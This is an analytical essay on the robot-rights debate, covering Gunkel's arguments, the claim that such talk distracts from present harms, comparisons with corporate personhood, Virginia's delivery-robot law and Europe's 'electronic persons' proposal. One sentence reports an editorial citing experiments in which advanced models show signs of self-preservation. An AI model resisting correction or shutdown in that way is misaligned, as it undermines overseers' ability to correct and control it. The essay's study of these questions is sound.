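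Gunkel also points out that people once ridiculed the idea of rights for animals, and for every group of human beings then excluded, as Devlin (2019) reports in *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*. In Britain, according to The Independent, Westminster at first laughed at the man who proposed an animal law, and one opponent worried that people might be punished for boiling lobsters or eating oysters alive. Parliament passed the Ill-Treatment of Cattle Act in 1822. Two centuries later, members of the House of Lords again raised concerns about lobsters, in response to a law to recognise animal sentience.

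Gunkel may oversimplify this history. *Moral machines thinking otherwise* (2012), a review of *The Machine Question* on Conscious Entities, doubts that ancient societies excluded women from morality altogether, and mentions Eve and Pandora. Both are blamed for a great deal in their stories, which makes sense only if they are moral agents.

Even if the history is right, we can learn little about robots from it. We remember the ridiculed causes that won and forget most of the others, so we overestimate how often such causes win. Cattle also had an advantage that robots lack, since anyone could see that a beaten ox was in pain. In Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Gunkel himself says that current technologies have no interests.

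Moral concern for one group need not reduce concern for another. In 1824, William Wilberforce, who had led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, helped to found the society that became the RSPCA. Britain's colonies still had slaves then, and someone could have called the suffering of cattle a distraction from theirs. This is only one man's example, so it doesn't tell us what usually happens.

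In a sentence that Devlin quotes from *Robot Rights*, Gunkel claims only that people can develop and debate rights for robots without "necessarily" taking anything away from humans. The word "necessarily" makes this easy to defend, because the claim would hold even if doing so usually did take something away. The sentence also groups developing rights with debating them, although only one of the two could take something away from humans.

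He is bolder in the Machine Ethics podcast, where he says that thinking about robots could help people deal with the climate crisis by giving them a vocabulary for things that are neither human nor animal but might still have legal standing. He adds that this would put human rights in a broader perspective without marginalising them. Thinking about robots might help, but his own account suggests that environmental thought has mostly helped people think about robots, rather than the reverse. The Māori campaign he mentions, to have a New Zealand river recognised as a legal person, did not depend on anyone's theory of robots, and he says that he came to robots partly through environmental philosophy.

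### Looking for the lost attention

The literature on robot rights has grown. Harris draws on a systematic search, published in 2021, that found 294 academic publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities. By 2022 Gunkel was saying that the field had "exploded" since the time when he could easily keep track of who was arguing what. But this growth alone doesn't show that other subjects lost attention, and Harris notes that it partly reflects the growth of academic research in general.

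In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) compared research on robot rights with research on reducing bias in algorithms. They argue that too much ethical attention to hypothetical machines draws attention away from documented harms to people. To test this, they counted publications in each field, along with the grants and policy documents linked to them.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Bias mitigation |
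|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Unique grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10.3 |

The two fields produced similar numbers of publications, but bias research had about three times as many grants per publication and seven times as many policy documents. Karthikeyan and Boudourides call this mismatch the blind spot, which is a strange name because funders and policymakers favoured the research on harm to people. If robot rights were taking support from that research, one would expect the opposite. Elsewhere they say that work on such harms remains comparatively underfunded, which is hard to reconcile with their counts. They also acknowledge that the figures don't show one topic displacing the other.

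Even the similar publication totals are hard to interpret. Their figure for robot rights is about 33 times the total from the 2021 search. Some of the difference must come from recent growth, but most of it probably comes from a much looser definition of the subject. For the other total, they counted only work on bias, which leaves out research on surveillance and data workers' pay, two of the subjects Birhane and van Dijk care about most.

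The charge has spread to newspapers. In a January 2026 editorial on legal rights for AI, The Guardian warned that discussion of "sentient" AI risks being "a dangerous distraction". It then cited a leading researcher's observation that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, which suggests a worry about keeping AI under control rather than about low-paid data workers. Other critics say that talk of AI escaping human control also distracts from present harms, and researchers have tested that version of the charge.

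In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

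People who read the alarming headlines mostly did not rate present harms as less serious than the control group did, which suggests that the headlines did not distract them from those harms. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, although the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

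One result favoured the critics. In the second study, people who had read the alarming headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce the drop, and the estimated rise of 0.11 points was too small to distinguish from no change.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result in support of a general rule that concerns about AI tend to reinforce each other. The rule may not extend to robot rights. A headline about AI wiping out humanity gives readers a reason to be wary of AI, and they could easily become wary of biased hiring software too. A headline about a suffering chatbot encourages sympathy for AI, which might make readers less wary of it. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions just after people had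 read a few headlines, while Birhane and van Dijk are concerned with how ethicists spend their working lives. Researchers could address the difference in topic fairly cheaply by repeating the experiment with headlines about AI feelings and rights.

The most recent critics offer arguments but no measurements. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, accuse a group of technology activists of trying to "flip" public worry about what AI does to people into worry about AI's own fate. Their examples include the AI company Anthropic, which has banned abusive behaviour towards its models. But they describe the activists as few but growing in number, and say the American midterm elections of November 2026 showed increasing public concern about AI's impact. Concern for people evidently didn't collapse, though it might have grown faster without the activists.

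Much of this newer criticism is about consciousness, but Gunkel does not base his case on consciousness. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *AI shadow prince*, complains that an obsession with AI consciousness keeps people focused on what AI is instead of what it does. Gunkel could agree with much of that, since under the relational approach people should also stop deciding how to treat a machine by first asking what it is. Even Birhane and van Dijk credit him with not relying on fantasies about sentient machines.

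Their example of the wheelchair user also supports their objection less than it seems to. In a 2022 interview with the Sentience Institute, Gunkel says that 12 American states had recently given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians in order to settle who has right of way. Legislators didn't have to believe that the robots were conscious to decide what a robot may do on a pavement and who must make way for it, and these are questions about robot rights in Hohfeld's sense. Anyone who wants to keep the ramp clear for Ackerman therefore has a reason to ask about robot rights.

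## Would rights for robots weaken people's rights and shield companies?

A legal right for a robot would restrict other people. If a delivery robot has the right of way at a crossing, drivers have to stop for it. Critics fear that such restrictions would fall mostly on workers, consumers and pedestrians, while the companies that own the robots would benefit. Birhane and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a 2024 paper, which adds a legal argument to the objections Birhane and van Dijk raised in 2020.

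### The comparison with corporations

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale base their legal argument on the claim that no AI system is fully autonomous, since people supply its data, build it and decide where to use it. A robot would therefore exercise its rights through somebody, and they expect that to be the company that makes or sells it. So they compare robot rights with corporate rights rather than human rights.

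American corporations gained their rights gradually. Cory Doctorow recounts on his blog, Pluralistic (2026), how the Supreme Court applied the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to a railroad in the late 19th century. In the Citizens United case, corporations later won a right to spend money on politics. In the Hobby Lobby case, a company won the right to act on its founders' religious opposition to abortion, at the expense of its female employees. Birhane and her co-authors say corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) similarly complains that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability.

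Doctorow also compares corporate personhood to a warning from opponents of women's suffrage, who said every husband would get two votes because his wife would vote as he told her. He calls this a libel against women, but writes on Pluralistic that corporate personhood has created the danger they described. The warning would apply at least as well to robots, since the company that trains a robot has a lot of influence over what it asks for.

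Rights can also limit what governments decide. A city council that wants to restrict a product can normally weigh the evidence and decide. But if somebody has a right to the product or its use, a court may strike the restriction down even if the council's evidence is good. Citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Birhane and her co-authors say that badly chosen rights "short-circuit" democratic debate and research into whose claims should come first.

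Birhane and her co-authors conclude that companies could program their products to claim a right to be left alone by the state, and so escape responsibility for the harm the products do. Suppose a regulator orders a company to retrain a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous medical advice. Today the company has to defend the product in its own name. If the chatbot had a right not to be altered, the company's lawyers could resist the order on the chatbot's behalf and present themselves as its protectors. Birhane and her co-authors call robot rights a "smoke screen" for this reason, and also because they think the idea hides the harm AI does to workers and the environment.

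They offer American gun ownership as a warning, arguing that many owners are intensely attached to their weapons and that the Supreme Court has put owners' rights above public safety. But the guns themselves have no rights. The example shows that courts can make a technology harder to regulate by protecting its owners, which could happen with AI even if robots had no rights.

The comparison with corporations is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether robots could be conscious, and it describes something that has already happened to another artificial entity. But it generalizes from some rights to all of them. Doctorow complains about decisions on large constitutional and religious freedoms, and a legislature could give a robot much narrower rights.

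### A right to privacy but no vote

Gunkel's main reply is that his critics confuse robot rights with human rights. He insists that a household robot could have the right to privacy that the Bensoussans proposed and still not have the right to vote. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) makes the same point about legal personhood, which lawmakers can grant with some rights and not others. Children, for example, are legal persons but can't vote.

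Gunkel's reply answers anyone who thinks a robot with one right must have them all, but it doesn't show that a narrow right is harmless. Suppose the household robot records a burglary, or an assault by one member of the family on another, and the police ask for the recording. Somebody has to decide whether to waive the robot's privacy. If the family decides, the right is really the family's, and the law could have given it to them directly. If the manufacturer decides, the company has gained a reason to withhold evidence, perhaps including evidence of a fault in its own product.

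A narrow right might not stay narrow. In its account of corporate personhood, Built In's *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* separates whether a being has legal status from which rights come with it, and that supports Gunkel. But it also says that courts never settled on one theory of corporate personhood, and American corporations ended up with rights that few people would have predicted when the Supreme Court protected a railroad. A legislature can decide what it grants, but it has less control over what judges later infer from the grant, especially if they read it as constitutional.

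Some critics fear more generally that each new right-holder leaves less for the existing ones. One reply, in an essay on OpenGlobalRights, is that the supply of rights isn't fixed, and that courts and legislatures can settle conflicts between old and new holders. This is true, but existing holders can still lose in those conflicts, as Hobby Lobby's employees did when the company won its case. Fasel considers fears for human rights justified and proposes to give AI systems entitlements by group, according to what he calls their "quasi species", so that no individual has to qualify by its own abilities. His proposal would protect humans who lack those abilities, but it wouldn't stop a company from using the rights of a whole group of robots it owned.

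### Suing the robot

Gunkel also replies that corporations are legal persons without being conscious. This shows only that a robot could be a legal person too, not that making it one would be wise, and his critics rely on the same comparison with corporations to argue against him.

Gunkel accepts the comparison with corporations. In his 2022 interview with the Sentience Institute, he said that corporations may be a better guide to AI than animals are, since people make both corporations and AI, and neither need have a single location. But while his critics see personhood as a way of avoiding accountability, he thinks it creates accountability. The corporation moved from the category of things to the category of persons, he said, "because we wanted to be able to sue it".

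Whether Gunkel is right depends on who has the money to pay damages. Corporations are worth suing because they usually own something, but a robot might own very little. A company with $10 million in the bank could make each of its delivery robots a separate legal person with a $5,000 account. Suppose one of them knocks over a pedestrian, whose hospital bill is $80,000. If only the robot is liable, she can win her case and still be $75,000 short, while the company owes her nothing. If the law also makes the company liable, or requires it to buy insurance, she gets the full sum, but the robot's personhood has contributed nothing.

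Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *Machines Cannot Feel or Think, but Humans Can, and Ought To*, credits Gunkel with a further reply, that debating machine rights could stop accountability from shifting from designers to their products. Gunkel's own words are less definite. In his 2020 essay he asks when it would make sense to say "It's the robot's fault", but leaves the question open. In the interview he says that how robots enter our moral and legal systems is "entirely ours to decide", and that people must therefore address the question responsibly. These remarks could support the reply Salvaggio describes, since a robot's maker may get to decide who answers for it if people never discuss the question, although a debate could also reach the wrong answer.

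Salvaggio sympathises with the reply but sides with the critics. He expects companies to use talk of machine experience to demand exceptions for their products, such as a "right to learn" that would override people's rights over their data. Calling restrictions on a chatbot "censorship" would also spare its maker the hard work of deciding what the chatbot should say.

### Virginia's delivery robots

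The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) gave delivery robots on sidewalks and crosswalks "all the rights and duties of a pedestrian under the same circumstances". The robots had to weigh less than 50 pounds without their cargo and go no faster than 10 miles an hour. Hohfeld's four parts of a right help to work out what the robots received.

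| Part | What the robot has, if we read the act literally | Who can use or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | It may use sidewalks and crosswalks, unless the locality has closed them to robots | The operator, who decides where to send it |
| Claim | Drivers owe it the same care at a crossing as they owe a pedestrian | The authorities, or an operator suing over a damaged robot |
| Power | None: it can't sue, sign a contract or waive its right of way | The operator, who can do all of these |
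| Immunity | None: localities could ban it from designated sidewalks | Nobody in 2017, though operators later gained some protection from local rules |

On a literal reading, the robot holds a privilege and a claim, but a human being or a company has to act on both. The same is largely true of its duties. The robot must give way to pedestrians, but it has no money to pay a fine. The 2017 act required each device to carry its owner's name and contact details, and required an operator to control or monitor it while it was moving. Anyone who used one to commit a crime was criminally liable.

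In *The Virginia Incident*, a 2022 blog post, Thomas Basbøll denies that the robot holds even the privilege and the claim. He argues that in Hohfeld's scheme only persons can have rights and duties towards one another. He compares the robot to a plank that a man carries down the street. The man has to make sure that neither end hits anyone, but nobody thinks that the plank has duties. Basbøll also found a passage in the Virginia code about the rights and privileges of "a bicycle or the operator of a bicycle", which would be absurd if lawyers took it literally. He predicts that a court would immediately dismiss any lawsuit brought on behalf of a robot.

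After some correspondence, Basbøll and Gunkel agreed on how they differed. Gunkel thinks legal relations exist between drivers and robots, as they do between drivers and pedestrians. Basbøll thinks the relations are between drivers and the robots' operators, and that the robot is only something the operator has a right to use.

Basbøll seems to have the better reading, and both of the usual theories of rights support it. Under the will theory, the right belongs to the operator, who can demand or waive it. Under the interest theory, a robot can't hold the right unless it has interests, and Gunkel grants that current machines have none. Gunkel's point about meaning still holds, though, because Virginia's legislators used the word "rights" for a small set of traffic rules that didn't include the right to vote.

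The answer to who gained is less favorable to Gunkel. Starship Technologies, which makes delivery robots, worked with the bill's two sponsors to draft it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Virginia becomes the first state to allow delivery robots to use sidewalks* (2017). Amazon and Grubhub wrote to lawmakers in support, Law Street Media reported. Customers presumably gained some convenience, but pedestrians have to share the sidewalk with the robots.

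Later changes went further in the companies' favour. A University of Richmond blog describes a bill to raise the weight limit for robots tenfold to 500 pounds, and the code now sets that limit. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*, localities can still close designated sidewalks to robots, but in most cases they can't tax them, license them or regulate their design, which in Hohfeld's terms is an immunity. The original duty to yield to pedestrians is now a duty to yield to "or otherwise not unreasonably interfere with" them. The civil penalty for a breach is at most $50.

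Other states have laws like Virginia's. Pennsylvania allows robot "pedestrians" of up to 550 pounds to travel at 12 miles an hour, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Opposition there came largely from pedestrian and accessibility advocates and from unions such as the Teamsters. The laws benefited Amazon and FedEx.

The critics are therefore right that companies benefit, but Virginia did not let operators blame their robots, which is the benefit the critics most fear. The current Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* requires each operator to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and the rule on criminal liability remains, although the section no longer requires someone to control or monitor each moving robot. The companies gained access to public space and freedom from many local rules. Legislators could have granted both without mentioning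 robot rights, by writing that operators may send robots along sidewalks and that drivers must give way.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament came closer to what the critics fear in a February 2017 resolution, which asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. This status would make the robots responsible for damage they caused. As Wang recounts, the resolution also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

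In April 2018, 156 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics from 14 countries objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that a robot's legal status could not be derived from that of a natural person (a human being). Critics worried most that manufacturers would use the new status to pass responsibility to their machines. More than 250 people eventually signed the letter. The European Union never created electronic persons.

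Gunkel was more interested in the two sides' shared assumption that a robot must be either a person or a piece of property. He attacks this division in *Person, Thing, Robot*. He may be right about the assumption, but an injured pedestrian needs to be paid. Compulsory insurance, which the Parliament included in the same document, is the better tool because it can pay her whichever category the robot belongs to.

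The episode gives some support to the reply that Salvaggio attributes to Gunkel. People debated robot personhood in public and noticed that it might let manufacturers escape responsibility, and the proposal went no further. But it was opponents of the proposal who pointed out this danger, and the proposal itself had created some of it.

Companies can also seek protection without giving robots any rights. An Illinois bill of February 2026, which Wang describes, would protect developers of the most advanced models from civil damages even if a model killed or injured more than a hundred people or caused losses above $1 billion. The protection would apply only if the developer had published its safety procedures beforehand and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Because the bill would shield developers directly, refusing rights to robots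 would not prevent that protection.

At a Senate hearing that autumn, the Republican Josh Hawley said that AI models are products and that the people who build them should be responsible. The Democrat Ruben Gallego pointed out that where existing law requires proof of intent, a company might escape liability because the AI itself carried out the act. A company could benefit from this gap even if everyone agreed that the AI was a mere thing.

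### Rights against companies, and laws against personhood

In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, the legal scholars Su and Teo (2026) set out four arguments for giving rights to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. The first extends the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The second is that agents are becoming so common in social life that the law needs to fit their actions into its rules on responsibility. The third is based on what agents can do, such as helping large groups coordinate. The fourth is that rights could counter the concentration of corporate power over AI rather than shield companies. Like Gunkel, Su and Teo separate the question of rights from that of consciousness.

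Su and Teo's fourth argument addresses Birhane and her co-authors' own concern about shielding companies, and it could work if the right held against the company and someone independent could enforce it. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to advise borrowers, and the agent has a claim against the bank not to receive secret instructions to recommend the most expensive loan. The claim limits the bank's power if a regulator or a borrower can enforce it, but it is useless if only the bank can speak for the agent. Lawmakers could achieve much the same by forbidding banks to give such instructions. Su and Teo address this objection that legal duties alone would be enough, but it is hard to answer for an agent without interests of its own.

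Gunkel could still use Su and Teo's argument, which is a better reply than pointing out that robot rights can be narrow. The narrow right that robots have in Virginia mainly helps the companies that run them. The rights Su and Teo have in mind could be quite broad and still help people, as long as those rights constrain the robot's owner.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue the opposite in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), calling AI personhood unjustified and disastrous. If they are right, Gunkel's argument is weakened less than one might expect, because he doesn't conclude that robots are persons and his household robot needs only one right. But he could no longer take comfort from the example of corporations. They show that the law can make an artificial entity a person, which doesn't help him if doing so with AI would be disastrous.

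By June 2026 at least nine American states had proposed or passed laws denying personhood to AI, according to a count by the University of Pennsylvania's *Regulatory Review* that Wang cites. An Ohio bill would also declare that no AI system is conscious. Gunkel could answer that legal personhood doesn't require consciousness, since Ohio's corporations aren't conscious either. A ban on personhood would prevent the arrangement in which a robot with $5,000 takes the blame for its owner. But it would not necessarily stop a state from giving delivery robots the rights of pedestrians, as Virginia did without making them persons, and it would not by itself close the gap that Gallego described.
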